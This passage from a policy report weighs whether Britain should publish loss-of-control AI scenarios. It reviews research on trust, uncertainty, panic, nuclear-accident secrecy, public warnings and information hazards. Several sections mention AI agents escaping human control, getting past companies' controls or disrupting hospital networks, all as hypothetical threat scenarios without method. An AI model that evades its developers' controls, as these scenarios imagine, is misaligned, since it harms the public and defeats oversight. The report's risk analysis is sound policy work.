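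*The effect of transparency in trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea, with 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students. Some students read government web pages about how officials had reached a decision, what a policy involved or what it had achieved. Control groups read nothing. The Dutch pages were about local air pollution and the Korean ones about identity theft. Students then rated the organisation's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

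Korean students who read a full account of the decision-making rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower than the control group did. A balanced account of a policy's good and bad sides lowered the rating by about 0.4 points. Neither account significantly changed how honest or benevolent they thought the government was, and neither had a significant effect on the Dutch students in the study. The researchers suggest that culture explains the difference between the countries, but the topics and levels of government also differed, and some of the groups were small.

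The fall in perceived competence matters most for loss of control. If officials admitted that no minister could order a developer to shut down its agents, readers might think, perhaps rightly, that the officials were honest but less capable than they had assumed. A fall in trust does harm if the government deserved the trust, but otherwise it is a sensible response to new information.

Grimmelikhuijsen's thesis, *Transparency and trust*, called openness a "hygiene factor", meaning that it does not raise trust, but people who find the government less open than they hoped may trust it less. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, told some people about American freedom of information rights and found that this had no effect on their trust in government agencies, or a slightly negative one. *25 Years of Transparency Research*, a review, concludes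 that openness works better for increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption than for building trust. Those other benefits are good reasons to publish a register.

### Admitting uncertainty

An honest entry on loss of control would admit that nobody knows the likelihood well. Officials might fear that this would make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

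The researchers measured the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Across the four experiments combined, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). The verbal warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and in its source by 0.21.

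The result for ranges also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, the BBC News website randomly showed readers different versions of a live article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the unemployment rate thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

In another of the experiments, van der Bles and colleagues tested a wider range, reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is nearly thirteen times the bottom, yet trust in the figure did not fall significantly. Loss of control is far harder to measure than unemployment, and the three invented estimates for it discussed earlier, from 0.5% to 15%, differ by a factor of 30.

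A likelihood score is also a forecast, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future than about the present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave some of 2,309 British adults a forecast of 591 Covid-19 deaths a day for the following week, either alone or with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly affect trust in the number or its producers. In a larger study of present-day figures, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly affect trust in the source.

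These results favour publishing a range over saying only that the likelihood is uncertain. An entry with no score would resemble the verbal warning, which reduced trust the most, although people in the experiments were also given a number. The experiments are less useful for judging confidence ratings, because the researchers tested uncertainty about the number, not about the evidence behind it.

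### Trust can rise while support falls

The best evidence that openness can increase trust comes from research on vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared open messages with vague ones in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

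A British trial found a smaller benefit. In April 2021, researchers randomly gave 2,928 adults one of three vaccine messages, according to The Communication Initiative. One was a persuasive message adapted from the NHS website, and the other two set out the risks and benefits and admitted what was uncertain. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that this balanced approach did not make a message less trustworthy overall, and that people who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

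A more recent experiment points the other way. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public statement on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to emphasising that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an online test of both versions with nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new wording saw vaccines as riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the health authority less.

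The two results are compatible if people respond to what officials disclose as well as to the fact that they disclose it. Petersen's open messages described real drawbacks, while the CDC emphasised doubt on a question where scientists broadly agree. Experts do disagree about loss of control, so it would be accurate to say so in a register entry. Describing only the most extreme scenario, without indicating how unlikely it is, would make the opposite mistake to the CDC's by understating the uncertainty.

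The evidence on AI is less encouraging. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in Britain to read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Human officials did the work in some descriptions, and an AI system did it faster and better in others. Some of the AI versions included a paragraph warning that the government could become unable to manage without the system, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

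Describing only the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. When any of three risks was added, trust fell below its level with human officials. Participants' sense that people were losing control over important decisions rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and roughly two-thirds wanted the state to use less AI. The first risk, dependence on the system, is close to passive loss of control as the term is used in this report.

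However, Wuttke and colleagues compared people who had heard about a risk with people who had not, not an open government with a secretive one. The fall in trust may therefore be a reaction to the danger rather than to the disclosure. The government in their descriptions also chose to create the risk. If an agent escaped from a company's laboratory, people might blame the company instead.

Ministers want hospitals and departments to use more AI, and the fall in support suggests that publishing a scenario could make that harder. Publication could also increase support for regulating developers, since perceived risk and trust may both affect whether people back AI rules, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) argues. Whether these effects count for or against publication depends on which policy one prefers, but if a government hides a risk to protect its policy, public support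 for that policy is not informed.

### When people discover a secret

Testing whether secrecy destroys trust when people discover it would require at least two groups, one that hears about a risk from the government and one that later learns the government knew and kept quiet. The nearest experiment concerns false confidence. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine an official announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that the official said it was 60% effective. The other half read that the official gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained why there was no exact figure and promised less. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

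Both groups trusted the official equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34), even though the cautious version was also wrong (40% is outside its range of 50% to 70%).

This is moderately good evidence that overconfidence backfires, although the two announcements differed in several ways and the situation was imaginary. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because the confident official made a claim that turned out to be false, whereas a government that keeps a register private may have said nothing false.

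### The reactor study that stayed unpublished

A well-documented case of official secrecy about a worst-case scenario began in 1957, when Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, what a major accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC published the study, known as WASH-740, and said that such an accident was extremely unlikely but nobody would ever know its exact probability.

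Opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted the report, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by Wellock (2021), the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's safety work. In 1964 the congressional committee on atomic energy asked for an update, which the AEC hoped would improve matters. The new results were worse, because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material.

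The AEC then tried to show that the accident was too unlikely to worry about. Because it had little operating data, a contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean as many as two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second method gave much lower probabilities. Even its pessimistic estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's own staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

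Wellock emphasises this failure to put the consequences in context. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, says the AEC feared that publication would increase opposition to new reactors. Both explanations are probably true, since the AEC wanted a reliable probability largely to reassure people.

Campaigners knew the update existed and asked for it, but the AEC refused. It also refused Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, but promised an entirely new study, which made no progress because the staff were busy with licence applications. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release the document, including its estimate that an accident might kill about 45,000 people. WISE International instead credits a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the two accounts may describe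 parts of the same campaign.

By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities properly. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted studying the consequences at all. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. After the release, the AEC sent Rasmussen to tell Congress that WASH-740's worst-case figures were "far from reality". His draft of August 1974 found that most accidents would do limited harm, but it put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times the one-in-a-million figure that experts had been repeating. It also identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, a finding regulators used after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

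Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and public support for nuclear power fell during the decade. This case does not show that secrecy caused either. The AEC had already lost an important environmental lawsuit in 1971, and in 1972 opponents had accused it of silencing one of its own staff in hearings on emergency cooling. Members of Congress were discussing breaking up the agency before the update came out. Wellock cites no survey that separates the effect of the hidden report from other causes.

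The published 1957 study may have done more damage than the hidden update. Time magazine judged that the study had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power than any other argument by its critics. Keeping the update private may therefore have protected support for several years, but the AEC did not control its eventual release, which came when the agency's reputation was already poor. The harm to safety was clearer. The AEC had shelved the problem of accident probabilities in the 1960s, and when Rasmussen took it up, he found dangers the experts had overlooked.

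The case also shows a danger of publishing an entry without a likelihood score. If officials publish a death toll without saying how likely it is, they leave critics to supply their own estimate. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited Rasmussen, wrote that studying consequences alone "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified".

### A risk acknowledged but not shown

The British government's position resembles the AEC's after it refused Senator Gravel. The unpublished AI Risk Register is publicly known to contain loss-of-control scenarios, and people could still discover their contents.

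How much a leak would matter depends on what officials say in the meantime. The AEC excluded the worst accidents from its environmental assessments because it considered them too unlikely to be credible, so the 45,000 figure contradicted its public position. British officials have openly warned about loss of control, so a leaked scenario consistent with those warnings might cause little surprise. If the register scored the likelihood at 4 while ministers were telling hospitals not to worry, the leak would contradict that reassurance, like the 40% figure in Batteux and colleagues' experiment. A government that won't publish is safest if it sounds no more confident in public than it is in private.

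Acknowledging the risk without saying what anyone is doing about it probably lowers trust, though researchers have not tested this for loss of control. Wuttke and colleagues came close to testing it when they told people about a risk and offered no remedy. They advise governments to explain how they are dealing with such risks, but did not test whether an explanation would restore trust. Robert Böhm, who led the CDC study, similarly says that officials who communicate uncertainty should always add "a clear recommendation for action", according to LISAvienna, which supports life sciences in Vienna.

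General reassurance is unlikely to be enough to build public trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust in government AI projects or their support for them. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI mattered more. A register entry that named the department in charge and the number a hospital should call would be more specific, and might do better.

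Surveys suggest that any effect will depend on how much people already trust the government. The same review reports that in Thailand in 2024, trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government as a whole. In Portugal that year, people considered transparency and strong regulation most important for building trust in AI in public administration. Hong Kong residents were more sceptical than Australians in a 2022 survey, especially about the transparency of AI and about government projects. Before mentioning AI, Wuttke and colleagues recorded trust in British ministers at 3.21, which is below the middle of the scale.

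Trust in AI companies also matters, because an official scenario would rely partly on developers' tests and incident reports. A reader who trusts the Cabinet Office but not OpenAI might still doubt an entry. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* notes that researchers have neglected how people's perceptions of AI risk relate to their trust in the industry and those who govern it.

The government could test a draft entry before publishing it, as the University of Copenhagen researchers recommend for new health messages. One group could read the scenario alone, another the scenario with a general assurance, and a third the scenario with the responsible department and its plans. A fourth could be told that the government had a scenario but would not show it. Wuttke and colleagues paid each of their 1,201 recruits 90 pence, so paying the same number of people at that rate would cost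 about £1,100.

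## Whether publication would cause alarm

The same test could measure how frightened each version made people. But officials who want to avoid "alarm" may have different reactions in mind. People might flee or hoard food, worry for months, or decide that nothing can be done. They might lose interest in the harm AI already does, or sell their shares in AI companies. They might ignore the next warning because the last one came to nothing. These reactions vary widely in how harmful and how likely they are.

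### Panic

Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters for decades and found very little. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, distinguished two common meanings of the word: extreme and groundless fear, and flight in which people break even the strongest social rules, for example by abandoning their children. He concluded that such flight is rare, brief and usually limited to a handful of people. Clarke (2002), in *panic*, quotes him as saying he could point to only "a very few marginal instances" of it in nearly 700 field studies.

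In one of Clarke's examples, a fire broke out in 1977 at a Kentucky nightclub with about 1,200 people in its main room. Most lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them. The fire killed 165 people. Clarke argues that more would have escaped if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner, so too little alarm may have contributed to the deaths.

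People in a burning building can see the danger, but a register entry describes something that may never happen, so two radio broadcasts are a closer comparison. In 1938 an American drama presented a Martian invasion as news. Quarantelli points out that only about 12% of the audience believed the story at all, and that the famous accounts of people fleeing came mostly from sensational newspaper reports. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictional bulletin about a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

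These broadcasts are weaker evidence than they look, because most listeners stayed calm about something they did not believe, whereas readers would presumably believe the Cabinet Office. Clarke also concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no statistical proof that panic is rare. He mentions exceptions such as uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm in the Second World War. Even so, a government would need a good reason to expect a few paragraphs in a planning document to cause panic when fires and bombing raids rarely did.

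### What officials do when they expect panic

Many officials expect panic anyway. In interviews about the 2009 flu pandemic for *Whose crisis?*, public health officers and medical staff worried about public panic, although some of the behaviour they feared never occurred. Some members of the public agree. In an April 2020 survey in Britain for *Trust and transparency in times of crisis*, some respondents defended the government for holding back information about Covid-19, most often saying it had to avoid panic or unrest.

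Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, asked how powerful people contribute to panic. They proposed that elites can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, and drew examples from their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They described their argument as "evocative, not definitive".

Officials' fear of panic can do harm even if nobody panics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, on the grounds that they might cause panic. Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, report that the delay endangered residents and that the government apologised for it in May. According to a note later added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication, officials and experts who knew that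 the Asian tsunami of December 2004 might be coming chose not to warn people because they feared a panic.

Researchers have hardly measured how often such decisions happen. Tavori and colleagues reviewed 21 publications on how false beliefs about disasters affect emergency workers, and 14 of them discussed panic. Thirteen of the 21 were theoretical, and only one compared which responses people with and without such beliefs preferred.

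The cases also involve hours or days when a warning could have moved people out of danger. A government that leaves loss of control off its register gives planners less time to prepare, which is serious but less immediate. Fukushima is a better guide to what might happen during an incident. If AI agents were spreading through hospital networks, officials afraid of panic might wait to tell other hospitals, and those hospitals would lose the chance to disconnect their systems. Hospitals that had already read a scenario would at least understand the warning quickly, and officials might be less nervous about giving it.

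Reassurance can also go wrong over years. During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe to eat, until they announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably infected people. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, describes extensive fear across Europe over the disease and distrust of scientists and government agencies. He treats this as a different phenomenon from people running out of a building, and says it deserves more research than it has received. BSE shows that a population can be badly frightened without any stampede. It is weaker evidence about the effects of reassurance, because people would have had reason to fear a fatal disease in their food whatever ministers had told them earlier.

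### Lasting worry and fatalism

Sweden has come close to testing how people react when a government sends everyone frightening information. In 2018 its civil contingencies agency, MSB, sent 4.8 million households a brochure called *If Crisis or War Comes*, which covered dangers such as forest fires, cyber attacks and military conflict nearby. In January 2024, Swedish leaders warned at a defence conference that war could reach the country, and late that year MSB sent out a new edition of the brochure. The table combines figures from MSB (2019), MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) and MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025).

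| What people were reacting to | Felt worried | What they did or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 brochure | 24% | 22% had improved their home supplies and plans by January 2019 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 50% | 52% felt more committed to Sweden's preparedness |
| Warnings of war, January 2024 | 38% | 30% planned to improve their home preparedness |
| 2024 brochure | 39% | 63% planned to improve it, against 57% before the brochure |

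Worry was common, but the main reaction to both brochures was a feeling of responsibility, at 47% in 2018 and 45% for the new edition. MSB had expected the new edition to cause more worry because it reflected a more dangerous world. After the January warnings, just over 60% said their level of worry had not changed, and people downloaded the old brochure 25,000 times in a couple of days, compared with about 50 times on a normal day.

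The surveys provide less evidence about how long the worry lasted. In 2018, people questioned only two weeks after the first brochure were not generally more afraid than just before it, although they had become more afraid of severe power cuts and of attempts to destabilise democracy. The later surveys also lacked a comparison group of people who had seen no brochure or warning, and the one on the 2024 edition reached too few people over 65 to report their answers separately.

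Some people may suffer more than an average suggests. The BBC's *Swedish alarm after defence chiefs' war warning* reported that Sweden's civil defence minister said after the January warnings that he did not want people to lose sleep. But Bris, a national helpline for children, received more calls, mainly from children worried about war, according to the local newspaper Skaraborgs Nyheter. They had seen social media posts and heard adults discussing war on the news. The British government does not post its register to every home, but a paragraph about AI escaping human control could easily reach children the same way.

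The Swedish results also depend on the brochure having given people a list of things to do. A widely used theory of fear messages, the extended parallel process model, holds that people who see a serious threat tend to protect themselves if they think they can do something about it, and otherwise tend to manage their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. *Using Narrative Evidence to Convey Health Information on Social Media* points out that frightening people without building their confidence to act goes against the theory.

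The comparison with AI is weak here, because a family can store water before a storm but cannot inspect an AI company's tests or switch off an agent running in somebody else's data centre. Fatalism is therefore a more plausible danger than panic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that run or study public campaigns, conclude that messages about human extinction from AI have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no obvious link between extinction and their own lives. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raise concern more. Unlike a campaign, a register is not meant to mobilise people, but the same obstacles could make readers stop reading it.

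People can do more about the consequences of a loss of control than about its cause. Stored water is as useful in a shortage caused by an AI agent as in any other. The Cabinet Office announced in July that it would run a national campaign later in 2026 to encourage simple household precautions against dangers such as cyber attacks and floods, with new material for schools. The campaign could cover a long failure of digital services without mentioning AI.

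The register's main readers can do even more. A hospital, for example, can practise for a two-week outage. An entry on a permanent loss of control would give people outside government and the AI industry little to do, except perhaps press politicians to prevent it. Judging by the research on fear, this scenario is the most likely to cause dread without leading people to prepare.

### Distraction from present harms

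Some critics object mainly that fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, the time ministers spend on AI escaping human control leaves them less time for biased software, fraud or fake pornography.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophe for humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that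 differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

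One result fits the critics' theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a chance finding more likely, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not replicate it. The difference there was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

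This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about discrimination or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two things at once, but officials who spend a month on one scenario have a month less for everything else. Specialists faced this problem in 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 seemed for a few weeks to have a small chance of hitting Earth. Kathryn Kumamoto, who works on planetary defence, said that it "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing", according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*.

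An entry on loss of control would need an owner, a scenario and regular reviews, and the people best qualified to write it are probably already working on other AI risks. It would take some of their time, but not much if, as ministers' answers suggest, officials have already written the scenarios for the AI Risk Register. Britain's public risk documents also currently give more attention to present harms, since the official chapter on AI covers those and leaves out loss of control.

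### Lending the state's authority to speculation

A better argument for the critics is that a place on the register's matrix lends official authority even to a weak estimate, which a headline does not. Hoes and Gilardi note that some critics also say talk of extinction serves the technology companies. A product that might escape its makers' control sounds powerful, and that attracts investors. A company could quote the register to impress customers, or to argue that the government should let only a few large, well-guarded firms build advanced AI.

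How far this is true depends on an entry's sources. If officials relied on company forecasts of what AI will do in three years, they would be repeating a sales pitch, even if the company sincerely believed it. Incidents that the AI Security Institute observed itself would be a more reliable basis. A description of a hospital cancelling operations for a week because a supplier could not control its own agent would also do little to promote AI. Officials could mark which assumptions came from developers and which came from independent tests, although a company could still quote only the flattering parts.

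Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, tried to deal with this problem in a speech in October 2025. After raising the possibility that autonomous AI systems might evade human control, he acknowledged "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and promised to choose his words carefully. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as an optimist about technology. He added that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. The House of Lords Library reproduces the passage.

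He gave no likelihood or date, and made clear that he was talking about the future. This was about as careful as a public warning can be, and press coverage kept some of that caution. The Independent quoted his remark about Hollywood, but opened its report by saying that British spies were starting work on the risk from "rogue" AI, though he did not use the word "rogue" in that passage. A peer who tabled a House of Lords question about the speech quoted the danger but left out the qualifications.

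Officials writing an entry should likewise expect that a caveat in the next paragraph will often get lost, so they need to put the important limits in the sentence that people will quote. "AI agents disrupt hospital booking systems for up to two weeks" is much harder to turn into a film plot than "AI escapes human control". McCallum also told his audience that MI5 was "on the case", which may have been comforting but gave a hospital or a water company nothing to do. A register entry could be just as restrained and give them something to act on.

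### Investors and customers

The reassuring research on fires and bombing does not cover financial markets. Quarantelli deliberately left financial panics to economists, and Aguirre treats bank runs as a case in which fear does lead to a rush. The cases differ because pushing past others in a queue for a fire exit often slows everyone down, whereas a saver who expects others to empty the bank does better by getting there first. Even a saver who thinks the bank is sound may therefore join the run.

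Shareholders in an AI company could behave in the same way if they expected others to sell. But they would learn little from a general entry in a register. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving their own agents in 2026 and described what had gone wrong. A scenario about an unnamed supplier contains less information that affects share prices than those disclosures did. If officials named a company, or gave enough detail for readers to guess it, they could cause a sudden fall in its shares, so they would need to be very sure of their facts.

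Some loss of confidence among customers may be desirable. If a power company reads the scenario and delays giving an AI agent control of its network until engineers can switch it off safely, the entry has worked. But the entry would do harm if it also led the company to drop a harmless tool for summarising documents. Officials could reduce that risk by specifying which uses the scenario concerns, such as agents that can change critical systems without a person's approval.

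### Warnings that come to nothing

Most warnings in a risk register come to nothing, even if every score is right. Suppose officials correctly put the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident at 4% in each five-year period. There would still be about a two-in-three chance of getting through fifty years without one. Sceptics would have plenty of time to call the entry scaremongering, even though the estimate was right.

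The reporting of asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how scientists can handle such a warning in public. On 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid would hit Earth in December 2032 at just over 3%, the highest figure ever recorded for an object of its size. The European estimate peaked at 2.8%. Six days after NASA's peak, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%. Astronomers had published the figures as they changed, and NASA official Nicky Fox said the agency had "let the world see the science of planetary defense in action", according to The Space Review.

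ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes a rise in the estimated chance of impact followed by a sudden fall as the expected pattern. Suppose astronomers can narrow the asteroid's path only to a strip 100 Earths wide that includes Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of a hit is then 1%. If better observations shrink the strip to 33 Earths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. If the next set shrinks it again and leaves Earth outside, the chance drops almost to zero. The drop doesn't mean the earlier estimates were mistaken, because each was reasonable when the astronomers made it.

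Few members of the public would have known this. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* argues that the probability alone may not have given people much useful guidance. The episode also cannot show whether false alarms make people less responsive to warnings, since that depends on how they react to the next asteroid and perhaps later ones.

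The risk of losing control of AI would be harder to explain. The asteroid was either on course for Earth or not, and more observations were bound to reveal which. A year later, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) settled the remaining question of whether it would hit the Moon. No observation could rule out loss of control, because the danger depends on what companies build next and how well they guard it. The estimated risk might rise for years without an incident or an all-clear.

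Public trust might also fall because the warning worked. If hospitals limited what their AI agents could do and developers improved their monitoring, there might be no incidents, and people could take that as proof that the government had exaggerated. Officials already explain some changes between editions of the register. Whenever they changed the score for loss of control, they could say whether the danger had changed, the precautions had improved or the earlier estimate had been wrong.

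## Whether published scenarios help attackers or influence AI systems

Anyone can download the National Risk Register, including people who want to cause the emergencies it describes. A terrorist or hostile state might learn something from an entry on loss of control, although such an emergency could also happen without anyone intending it. AI systems could also encounter the entry, since developers train them on text from the internet and many can search the web.

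### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types of hazard he identified fit a published scenario.

The attention hazard looks the mildest. It arises when a warning points malicious people towards an idea they had overlooked. Bostrom reasoned that an attacker has to search through countless ways to do damage, and a list of what worries the authorities shortens that search. This can happen even if the idea is already public. For example, a gang that used AI only to write fraudulent emails might read about loss of control and wonder what would happen if it released an agent that nobody could stop.

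A scenario could also give attackers a method. Bostrom used the term "data hazard" for specific details that create a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and "idea hazard" for a general idea that someone with the right skills could act on without such details. A step-by-step account of how an agent got past a company's controls would be a data hazard, and even a sentence saying that an agent had done so might be an idea hazard, because knowing that something is possible encourages people to try it.

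Finally, a scenario could reveal which defences are weak. Bostrom would call this an enemy hazard, because the information makes an opponent stronger. He pointed out that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. This is awkward for a risk register, because finding those vulnerabilities is a large part of its purpose.

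Keeping scenarios secret can also be risky. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. British ministers have already confirmed that the unpublished AI Risk Register contains loss-of-control scenarios, so hostile readers know there are scenarios to look for.

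Bostrom deliberately left open how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. His categories help officials identify possible harms but are not evidence that those harms will occur.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence for attention hazards is a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief. It was on a stolen computer, one of two that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed that both came from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length.

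Al-Zawahiri wrote to Atif that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that they were simple to make. He may have had William Cohen, the US defence secretary, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was reportedly found in Afghanistan.

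The memo is unusually good evidence in one respect, because it was private and al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead Atif, a fellow leader, about where the idea came from. But he was summarising the group's history in a sentence, and others have given different accounts. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be partly right, since the attack gave Western officials one reason to worry in public.

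Al-Qaeda's broader interest in weapons of mass destruction also predated Cohen's broadcast. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure that the group adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for these weapons. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition that the leaders saw as an obligation. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, suggests that they probably wanted anthrax as a substitute for a nuclear bomb they doubted they could get. Western warnings therefore seem to have steered an existing ambition towards a particular weapon.

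The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The next scientist had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion began. Al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack. Its failure may not have been inevitable, because an American commission concluded in 2005 that the work had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had estimated.

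The memo shows that a public warning can influence what a dangerous group tries to do, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing. It also can't show whether the warnings did more harm than good, since they may have led governments to improve their defences.

The claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention, though, was that the weapons were easy to make. Officials could leave claims like that out of a register entry without losing much, because a hospital planning for two weeks without its booking system does not need to know how easily someone could cause a loss-of-control incident.

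### Tests of what a document adds

Since so much is already public, officials need to estimate marginal uplift, which is how much a document helps an attacker beyond what other available sources provide. RAND did this for a large collection of government maps and site data.

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed information from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then asked for an independent assessment of whether terrorists could exploit what remained. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) summarises the resulting test as three questions: whether the information would be useful to attackers, whether they could get it elsewhere, and whether withholding it would harm legitimate users more than it improved security.

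RAND researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and examined 629 datasets that seemed likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. At most 37 (fewer than 6%) looked useful to an attacker. At most six (fewer than 1%) were both useful and hard to find elsewhere, and agencies had already withdrawn or restricted those. The researchers found no dataset that an attacker would have needed. Companies, universities, local governments and private citizens often published the same information, and attackers could learn a good deal by observing the sites directly.

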